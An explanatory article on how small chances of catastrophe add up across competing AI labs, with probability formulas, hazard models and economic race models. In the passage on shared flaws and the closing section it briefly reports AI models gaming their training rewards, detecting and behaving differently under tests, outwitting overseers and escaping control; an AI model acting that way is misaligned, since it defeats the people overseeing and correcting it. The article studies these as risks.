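# Accumulated catastrophe probability and accumulated damage in AI development races

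## How does adding up risk differ from adding up damage?

Harm caused by many parties together can build up in two ways. In the first, each act does a little damage and the damage adds up, as when every emitter of greenhouse gases warms the planet slightly. In the second, each act usually does no damage but carries a small chance of setting off a single catastrophe that everyone would suffer. The second pattern matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI systems compete with one another. A company that skips a month of safety testing to stay ahead may hurt nobody but still make a catastrophe more likely.

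If 100 actors each destroy 0.1% of world output, together they destroy 10% of it for certain. If each actor instead runs an independent 0.1% risk of destroying all world output, the chance that none of them does is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The world then has about a 9.5% chance of losing all its output, and otherwise loses nothing.

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. It is 10% of output in the first case and about 9.5% in the second. The second figure is slightly lower because two actors may both draw the fatal result, but the world can be destroyed only once. In the second case, people lose either everything or nothing. Ranking dangers by expected loss alone would miss this and treat the two cases as nearly equal.

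Accumulated damage is the sum of many small losses, each of which actually occurs. Accumulated catastrophe probability is the total chance of a catastrophe, and each act that adds to that chance is a draw. For an AI company, a draw might be a training run or a model release.

Suppose someone inspects both worlds after the fiftieth actor has acted. In the first, output is down 5%, and a statistician can find the loss in the accounts, work out how much each actor contributes and forecast the losses still to come. In the second, where each act carries a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe, there is about a 95% chance that nothing has happened. If so, the accounts look just like those of a world where the acts were harmless, so fifty acts without a catastrophe are poor evidence of safety.

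If the other fifty actors stop, the first world stays 5% poorer until somebody rebuilds what it lost. The second world has lost nothing if no catastrophe has occurred, and its danger ends with the last draw. This assumes that any catastrophe immediately follows the draw that causes it. A stolen AI model could still cause a disaster years after its developer stopped work, so a real halt might leave some of the risk in place.

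Blame also divides differently. In the first world, a court could in principle hold each actor liable for 0.1% of the damage. In the second, all 100 actors take the same gamble, but if a catastrophe happens, one act caused all of it and the other 99 caused none. If no catastrophe happens, there is no victim to bring a case, and after a total loss there would be no court to hear one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A gamble that doesn't end in catastrophe is a more extreme case, because it leaves no harm to trace.

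When damage adds up, an actor destroys 0.1% of output regardless of what the other 99 do. When risk adds up, the effect of one actor's draw depends on the others. If the other 99 also draw, one more draw raises the total chance of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.1, because one of the others may already have caused it. That difference is trivial, but if the others carried a combined 50% chance of catastrophe, the same draw would add only 0.05 points. This would give some support to the excuse that one actor's restraint hardly matters.

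### The labs and their race

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes an AI race as developers or states rapidly building and deploying systems to gain a strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe ones. A lab that hurries gives up its safety margin, which is the testing, safeguards and time it spends keeping a model's risk down.

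Safety margins take time, which is what a racing lab has least of. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such a delay improves safety. One reader who replied to the post wondered whether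 Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway.

Competition can also reduce a safety margin. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem across the industry: a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no single lab could realistically slow down alone. By September the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace, within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but keeping to that pace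 is much harder than endorsing it. The labs also see benefits in competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Much of the vocabulary for dangers of this size comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck rather than through especially careful or wise technology policy.

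The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features make up that condition:

1. States cannot reliably watch for and stop illegal acts by individuals and small groups.
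2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

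In the paper, devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

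By that measure, the two invented cases differ greatly, though their expected losses are nearly equal. A hundred small losses cut output by 10%, which is a bad slump but far from devastation. Reaching the threshold for devastation through accumulated damage alone would take more than 500 such actors and over a decade without recovery. In the other case, a hundred small chances of catastrophe add up to a 9.5% probability of crossing that threshold all at once, with no smaller loss beforehand.

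Bostrom sorts civilizational vulnerabilities into four types, and gives each a thought experiment.

In Type 1, "easy nukes", some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. This would have happened if anyone could build an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, so no single bomber would need to be able to ruin civilization. Bostrom also includes technology that is harder to use but far deadlier, such as a germ that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make and kills billions after a single release. Type 1 therefore covers both accumulated damage, as more cities are destroyed, and accumulated probability, as each team working on the germ makes a single disaster more likely.

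In Type 2a, "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, so mutual fear could have set off all-out war.

In Type 2b, "worse global warming", no single actor can cause devastation alone, but a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. The example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, with an expected rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. In one variant, the gases build up for a long time with little observable harm before temperatures rise sharply. Accumulated damage, like accumulated risk, is therefore not always visible in time, and a quiet period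 alone is not enough to tell which of the two is building up.

In Type 0, "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. For example, a physics experiment might begin converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consume the planet. Bostrom reserves this type for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Experts do make errors of this sort. American scientists calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because an isotope of lithium that they had assumed would play no part in the reaction did contribute to it.

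These types differ in motive as much as in mechanism. A Type 1 disaster requires someone with very unusual values. In Types 2a and 2b, the incentives are strong enough to move ordinary people, companies and governments, so the rarity of people with such values offers little protection. A lab that releases a model early for commercial reasons has ordinary motives of this kind, but it is less clear which type its conduct belongs to, because on most days the release does no damage.

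### A lottery with many draws?

Several writers already describe the AI race as a game of chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were falling behind a rival, and likens several powers doing so at once to global Russian roulette. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI brings several independent catastrophic risks, which together make a catastrophe more probable than any one of them would. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper adds that these risks persist. The same kind of misuse could cause a disaster early in AI's development or long after someone has built AGI, so solving alignment once would not end the risk.

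In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, including how carefully a lab trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. This is a fair objection to fixed odds, but it does not settle whether the remaining risks add up from one model to the next, because each new model can still carry some risk even after developers have reduced it.

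*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents an economic model in which the odds of disaster change with the race. Two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at its own steady rate. The firms risk disaster only when the leader's capability is above the threshold, and the risk never shrinks as the gap widens. A year of development might therefore carry no danger or a great deal, depending on how far the leader's capability exceeds the threshold.

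The 9.5% in the invented case depends on 100 independent draws with known, equal odds, by actors who do no harm unless a catastrophe happens. Real labs may not meet any of these conditions. They use similar methods and could share a flaw, in which case their models would fail together or not at all. Their odds of causing a catastrophe are unknown and change with each lab's choices, and a race may do ordinary damage even without a catastrophe.

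## How do small chances of catastrophe combine?

The 9.5% figure for 100 equal actors is one case of a general rule that also covers unequal draws. If a draw causes a catastrophe with probability p1, the world survives it with probability 1 − p1. To come through two independent draws the world must survive both, which has probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Each further draw multiplies in another factor, so the chance that at least one of n draws causes a catastrophe is

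1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

Draws are independent if learning the outcome of one would not change anyone's estimate of the others. They may not be independent if labs share methods. The formula requires only independence, so the draws can have different probabilities and come in any order.

The chance that at least one of two independent draws is fatal is p1 + p2 − p1p2. The last term is the chance that both draws are fatal, which adding p1 and p2 counts twice. The correction is tiny for two 1% chances (1.99% instead of 2%) but large for two 50% chances (75% instead of 100%).

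Suppose three labs each do four major training runs a year, and each run carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. (The 1% is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate.) The chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year's 12 runs is 1 − 0.99^12, or 11.4%, close to the 12% from adding the individual chances. After five years and 60 runs, it is 45.3%, compared with 60% from addition. After ten years, it is 70.1%, while addition gives an impossible 120%.

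Although the total levels off, the fifth year is as dangerous as the first if the catastrophe has not yet happened. The first year adds 11.4 percentage points to the total and the fifth adds only 7.0, because there is a 38% chance that the catastrophe happened in the first four years.

As long as the chances are small, how they are divided among the labs hardly affects the total. Suppose one careless lab runs a 2% risk each time and two careful labs each run 0.5%. The chances still sum to 12% over the year, and the actual chance of catastrophe is still 11.4%.

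*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same multiplication to civilizations that face several independent kinds of danger. The paper starts by assuming that every survival rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each danger, so the average is one half. The chance of surviving N dangers is then 2^(−N), or about 6% for four dangers and less than 0.1% for ten. These chances are low mostly because of the starting assumption. Someone who gave each of the ten dangers a 1% chance of destroying the civilization would calculate a 90% chance of survival.

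### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Training runs happen at particular times, but a model in use could cause a disaster on any day. The natural measure of this ongoing risk is the hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. To convert a hazard to a probability, we can divide the period into very short intervals and treat each as a draw. The chance of surviving one interval is 1 minus the hazard times the interval's length. As the intervals shrink, the product of these chances approaches e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe during the period is therefore 1 − e^(−H).

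*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) bases its economic model of competing labs on cumulative hazard. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to about an 11% probability of catastrophe.

Unlike probabilities, cumulative hazards add exactly across months and across independent labs, however large they get. A probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P). A single 1% draw therefore corresponds to a hazard of 0.01005, and a 75% probability to ln 4, or about 1.39.

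When the probability of catastrophe is large, safety work reduces it by a smaller proportion than it reduces the hazard. For example, halving a cumulative hazard of ln 4 lowers the probability from 75% to 50%. To halve the probability to 37.5%, the labs would have to remove about two thirds of the hazard.

The 75% in Gan's model is a judgment about one scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers an 18-month takeoff period, from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan also runs the model at 25%, which reduces the probability to a third and the hazard to about a fifth.

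A cumulative hazard of ln 4 over 18 months averages about 7.7% a month, but the risk may be much higher in some months than in others. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which at full speed takes only the last three months. The first fifteen months then carry a 29% chance of catastrophe, and the last three carry a 65% chance for a world that has survived that long. People would more likely than not see fifteen months without a catastrophe before the most dangerous period. The flat 1% per run in the earlier example leaves out this variation, and it understates the risk in later years if more capable models are more dangerous.

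### State hazard and step hazard

Using a powerful system is one source of danger, and moving to a more powerful one is another. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls these state risks and step risks. The reference page *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, credits the book with the distinction but notes a few earlier mentions. A state risk grows with the time spent in the state, just as a soldier is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps his head above the parapet. A step risk comes from the transition itself, and its size need not depend on how long the transition takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

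In Gan's model, both kinds enter a single equation. At a given level of capability,

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S),

where speed is the capability gained per month and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Speed multiplied by time is just the capability gained. If safety knowledge stays fixed, a lab that covers the same ground twice as fast therefore runs the same step hazard, squeezed into half the time, and only half the state hazard. On those terms going slowly is worse. Gan finds that if safety knowledge never grew, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

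In the model, delay lowers the risk because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. Adding a month to a full-speed takeoff cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.11 through added knowledge but raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. If the whole takeoff took only nine months, the longer exposure would add about 0.06, and the net reduction would be little more than half as large. Whether delay helps therefore depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. Nobody has measured that rate for real labs; Gan fits it to another of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

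Halting training ends the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. If the three labs stop training after the first year, when the total probability of catastrophe is 11.4%, but keep their existing models in service at a combined hazard of 0.5% a month, the total reaches 30.3% by the end of the fifth year. That is much lower than the 45.3% they would reach from training alone if they continued.

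State risk is a reason to hurry if there is a realistic prospect of reaching somewhere safer, while step risk is a reason to prepare first. In his 2014 book, Bostrom thought the existing state risk to humanity was low enough that a decade's delay would add little risk and could allow useful preparation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he is much less willing to wait. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient whose small daily chance of dying accumulates. Much of the change comes from his counting only people already alive, 170,000 of whom die every day, whereas in the book he gave future generations full weight.

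Bostrom describes a rule, due to Binder (2021), for choosing when to begin the AI transition. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the transition. Waiting improves the overall chance as long as safety work raises the second factor by a larger percentage than background risk lowers the first. For example, if another year would raise the chance of a safe transition from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, then waiting is justified when the background risk is 1% a year.

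Surgery happens once, but three labs with four runs a year face something closer to a series of operations, where the patient must survive each one to reach the next. Bostrom concedes that there may be many incremental advances instead of a single launch, and expects his reasoning to still apply. It should, provided that the risk falls after the last operation. Gan makes a similar assumption by counting no hazard after the takeoff period.

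### What one lab's caution is worth

Let p be the chance that one lab causes a catastrophe and Q the chance that at least one of the others does. The combination formula gives a total of

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Q) = Q + p(1 − Q).

If the lab lowers p by one percentage point and the others change nothing, the total falls by 1 − Q points, where 1 − Q is the chance that nobody else causes the catastrophe. A one-point cut therefore lowers the total by a full point if the lab's rivals pose no risk, but by only a quarter of a point if together they pose a 75% risk.

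Many kinds of environmental damage may work the other way round. If we assume for simplicity that climate damage rises with the square of total emissions, doubling emissions quadruples the harm. Each further tonne then adds damage in proportion to the total already emitted, so everybody else's emissions make that tonne more harmful.

The contrast is easiest to see when three labs, and separately three emitters, stop one after another. The labs have equal shares of a cumulative hazard of ln 4, which gives a joint risk of 75%. The emitters each emit one unit, and damage is the square of total emissions, so together they do 9 units of damage.

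| Party that stops | Labs: points off the catastrophe probability | Emitters: units of damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.7 | 5 |
| Second | 23.3 | 3 |
| Third | 37.0 | 1 |

The first emitter to stop prevents more than half of all the damage. The first lab to stop removes only a fifth of the risk, even though it would pose a 37% risk if it were the only lab in the world. Cutting back helps most when other emitters pollute heavily, whereas a lab's caution helps least when its rivals are reckless. Each lab that becomes safe increases the amount of risk the next lab can remove by doing the same. The formula leaves out incentives, so it doesn't show how rivals would respond when one lab holds back.

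One lab's restraint still matters. If a lab cuts its own risk of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the world's chance of survival rises by about 1% of its previous value, however careful or reckless the lab's rivals are. When the total chance of catastrophe is 75%, that is a gain of about a quarter of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, this means about 20 million fewer expected deaths.

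The formula also implies that cutting the larger of two risks by one percentage point does slightly more good than cutting the smaller by the same amount, because each cut raises the overall chance of survival by one point multiplied by the chance of surviving the other risk. In an exchange on the EA Forum about his research on this effect, the philosopher Adam Elga mentions a case where one risk has an 80% survival probability and reducing it helps about 24% more than reducing the other. He agrees that the difference is modest when every risk has a survival probability above 90%. The effect therefore matters little for labs with risks of a few percent each, and becomes important only when the combined risk is already very high.

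### Ignoring tiny chances and ignoring tiny effects

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on mistakes in "moral mathematics", the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) warns separately about the two kinds of accumulation. He has in mind people who say their actions make no difference because so many others are involved.

One mistake is to ignore very small chances. Parfit grants that people might sensibly disregard a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death. But a nuclear engineer ought to consider a risk that small if it could kill a million people, or if she and her colleagues will run it very often. Suppose that each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. A hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run that risk a million times in ten days. By the combination formula, the chance of at least one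 catastrophe in that time is 63%.

High stakes and frequent repetition are thus separate reasons to take a small chance seriously, and for AI labs the stakes matter more. If there were only twelve training runs a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the yearly risk would be just 0.0012%, but that would still amount to 96,000 expected deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the same reasoning to the RHIC, a particle collider. It argues that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120, and that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill that many.

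The other mistake is to ignore effects too small to notice. In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of each of a thousand victims, and together they leave every victim in agony. His real-life cases include fishermen who each take a little too much from a shared lake, and drivers who save money by not repairing the device that cleans their exhaust. Parfit advises asking whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, as well as whether it does harm by itself.

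The warning about unnoticed effects applies to accumulated damage, and the warning about small chances applies to accumulated catastrophe probability. A lab that defends a hasty release by pointing out that nobody was hurt has addressed the release's effects, but not the objection that it carried a small chance of catastrophe.

Parfit thinks the warning against ignoring small chances is easier to defend than the one against ignoring imperceptible effects. In a 1981 letter to a philosophy journal, *Correspondence*, he wrote that people can plausibly claim that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance. He therefore needs a further argument to show that imperceptible effects matter. If pain could never get better by an unnoticeable amount, then a long enough series of unnoticeable improvements would leave a man in agony exactly as badly off as before,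 which is absurd. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that such effects matter but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. Their dispute is about imperceptible effects, so it gives no reason to ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe.

The warning about chances also has critics. In *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, which deals with acts such as driving a car, Hiller argues that people may properly ignore many small risks because human reasoning is limited. This is a fair defense of a driver with many other things to think about, but a much weaker defense of a company that employs people to think about catastrophic risk.

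Beckstead and Thomas raise a harder problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. If no chance is too small to count, then some finite prize is large enough to justify giving up a hundred more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning it. They call this recklessness, and show that a theory that avoids it must accept something else that is hard to believe. So Parfit's claim that "no chance, however small, should be ignored" when stakes are very high may be too strong. But the problem arises at odds like one in a trillion, so it doesn't justify a lab ignoring a 1% risk, or even a one-in-a-million risk, from its next training run.

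## Are the labs' risks separate lottery draws?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes its Russian roulette comparison from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which applies it to states. Others apply it to companies. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). In September a researcher left Anthropic, warning of the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

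Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the gamble with the first atomic bomb test, which some Manhattan Project scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of that would be acceptable, Compton answered three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. A single draw with a 10% risk is as dangerous as about 35,000 bomb tests, each at Compton's limit.

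In the usual game of Russian roulette, a revolver has one bullet in six chambers and the player spins the cylinder before each pull. Each pull therefore has the same known chance of firing, regardless of earlier pulls. The combination formula fits that game exactly. How well it fits AI labs depends on whether their failures are independent, how many draws they make, and whether the odds stay the same. The size of the odds also matters, because comparing the risks to a lottery suggests chances that are small but not negligible.

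### Shared flaws and separate flaws

Suppose that each of three labs has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27.1%. If instead a single hidden flaw decides the outcome for all three, they fail together or not at all, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10%. Each lab is equally dangerous in both cases, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying one lab. The shared flaw is an example of a common cause, a single fact that makes several labs fail or succeed together.

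Labs can also face a mix of shared and separate risks. If a shared flaw has a 5% chance of ruining all three labs, and each lab adds a separate risk of about 5.3%, each lab's risk is again 10%, but the chance that at least one fails is 19.2%. The highest possible chance is 30%, which would require that no two labs could both fail.

The labs have a lot in common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that one approach, deep learning, has dominated AI for at least a decade. A central training method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for behavior that stands in for what they want. Capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a model behaves as intended, its developers largely don't know why, and very different goals can produce the same behavior in training and different behavior later. Frontier models can also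 often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behavior in response. The whole field's methods share these weaknesses, so if the methods cannot produce a safe superhuman system, a second and a third lab that use them add little to the risk that one lab already runs.

Labs that face a shared difficulty can still fail separately. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, in which case each lab has a 19% chance of failing, or easy, in which case each has a 1% chance. Each lab's overall risk is still 10%. If three labs are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one fails is 24.9%, close to the 27.1% for fully independent labs. With three labs, a shared difficulty greatly reduces the total risk only if it nearly determines whether each lab fails.

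The question of independence also applies to different kinds of danger. A footnote in *Against racing to AGI* addresses the objection that its supposedly independent risks all depend on one assumption, that AI will become much more capable. The objection is right about probability, because all these risks would shrink at once if progress stalled. But the paper's case against racing depends mainly on a weaker claim, that removing one danger leaves the others in place.

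Diversity among labs raises the chance that at least one of them fails, because independent flaws give a higher total risk than a shared one. Engineers ordinarily expect diversity to make a system safer. If an aircraft has three backup systems that each fail 10% of the time, it loses all three only 0.1% of the time when they fail independently, but 10% of the time when they share a flaw. Diversity protects the aircraft because it needs only one working system, but it increases the risk of catastrophe if one failed AI system is enough to cause it.

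Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single powerful system that escapes might leave no way to regain control. But if a lab with a safe model could contain another lab's runaway system, the labs would be more like backups for one another, and diversity among them would help.

Using the same method at every lab doesn't always reduce the total risk. A shared method with a 30% chance of failure is worse than three separate methods with a 10% chance each, which together have a 27.1% chance of at least one failure. A shared flaw also changes how much a fix helps. When the flaws are separate, one lab that fixes its own lowers the total from 27.1% to 19%. When all three labs have the same flaw, with a 10% chance of failure, one lab's fix leaves the total at 10% because the other two still fail in the same circumstances. If that lab gives the fix to its rivals, the total falls to zero.

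### How many draws does a race contain?

So far each lab has made its own draw. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with only one draw, however many teams take part. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which ends the race. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took.

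A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack build on this model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). They note that the payoff of 0 for everyone means that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. The disaster need not be extinction, since a lesser accident that led to a complete ban on the technology might have the same effect on the firms.

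The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams have safety level s and one of them lowers its own by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains seε/μ. The cost is that it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and would then carry an extra risk of ε. Gain and cost balance when

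s = μ/(en),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's is known, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up: it is the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

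| Race | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1, two teams | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| e = 1, μ = 1, five teams | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1, two teams | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1, five teams | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5, two teams | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5, five teams | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

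More enmity always means more risk. So does a smaller μ, because a team then gains more ground by cutting corners. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If each team already knows its own capability, learning about its rivals' lowers the risk when enmity and μ are both low, and raises it when capability matters a great deal.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the last two rows are an exception. Teams that know their own capability but not their rivals' take risks only if they are weak. When μ is large, the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak, so five teams are safer than two.

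In a winner-only race, five teams can be more dangerous than two because stiffer competition leaves the winner with less safety, but there is still only one chance of disaster. If three labs would each carry a 10% risk as the winner, the total risk is 10%, the same as with a shared flaw. Unlike with a shared flaw, making the eventual winner safe removes the whole risk, even if its rivals learn nothing from it.

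The labs have trained and released many models, and none has ended the race. That counts against describing the race so far as a single draw, though the description may suit the last stage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such a stage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. They think there may be only one chance to get that right, because people who lost control could not go back to a safer arrangement.

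*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead divides a race into many steps. At each step a team either follows safety procedures or skips them to move faster. A team that skips them at every step has some probability of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. This probability is proportional to the share of steps at which a team skips the procedures, so in a race of a given length each additional step without them adds the same amount of risk.

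This is quite different from a lottery with a draw at every step. If a team that is always careless has a 60% chance of a setback, that chance is the same whether the race has a hundred steps or a million. With independent draws at 1% each, the total risk would be 63% after a hundred draws and almost 100% after a thousand.

In the main version of the model, the setback also ruins only the careless team. In a supplement, Han and colleagues let careful rivals lose some or all of their gains too. Even there, a careless team is equally likely to keep its gains whether its rival is careful or careless. If two careless teams each had an independent 60% chance of causing a setback that ruined both, their chance of ruin would be 84%. The supplement leaves it at 60%, which in effect treats the setback as having a common cause.

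In this model, the number of teams matters mainly because it affects how carefully they behave. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In one case, the prize is large and near, and careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. With two teams, everyone is better off if all are careful once the probability of a setback passes 33%, but most teams become careful only above 78%. Between those thresholds, the teams drift into carelessness that leaves them worse off. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which then wins the race. For example, if each team had a 10% chance of being careless, a group of two would include a careless team 19% of the time and a group of five 41% of the time.

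Even careful labs may disagree about which models are safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the "unilateralist's curse", under which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Each additional lab that can go ahead adds another chance that someone will underestimate the danger.

Other economic models come closer to the original picture, because any lab can bring the catastrophe on everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player bears the loss when one of them deploys a system that fails. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's stake. But more labs need not mean more draws. Gan works out the risk both when each lab adds its own hazard and when the labs divide a fixed hazard among them.

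### What safe draws teach

Unlike the odds of a lottery, the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown, so surviving a draw provides evidence about them. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe in every draw, or safe, with no risk. The first draw then carries a 5% risk.

If we start with a thousand worlds of each kind, about 349 of the dangerous worlds and all thousand of the safe ones survive ten draws. A surviving world therefore has about a 26% chance of being dangerous, and the risk of its next draw is a tenth of that, or 2.6%. Ten safe draws have roughly halved the estimated risk, although no world has become safer.

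Russian roulette can show both this effect and its opposite. The risk stays at one in six if the players spin the cylinder before each pull, but otherwise it rises from one in six to one in five, then one in four, until the sixth pull is certain to be fatal. If the gun might not be loaded, each harmless click makes it more likely that the chambers are empty.

Unknown odds also limit the total chance of catastrophe. Fifty independent draws at 5% each would carry a 92% chance. In the example, the chance is just under 50% and stays below 50% however many draws follow, because half of the worlds can never have a catastrophe. The hidden fact about the world works like a common cause of draws made at different times. It makes the draws depend on one another, so people can learn about the next draw from earlier ones.

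This comfort is limited, partly because a short record reveals little about small risks. If the dangerous world had a 1% risk per draw, people would need about 105 safe draws to become as confident as they were after ten in the example. Three labs each doing four major training runs a year would take almost nine years to reach that number. At 0.1% per draw, people would need more than a thousand safe draws.

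A more serious limit is that each major model tends to be more capable than the last, so labs do not repeat the same draw. Suppose that models in the dangerous world become a threat only when they can outwit the people overseeing them, and that no model can do so yet. Ten safe runs were then certain in both worlds, so they give no evidence about which world this is. The first run to produce a model that can outwit its overseers still carries a 5% risk.

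Experiments can't easily fill this gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of an intelligence recursion without risking the disaster the tests are meant to prevent. Existing models can be tested, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so a long series of good results would be weaker evidence than it looks.

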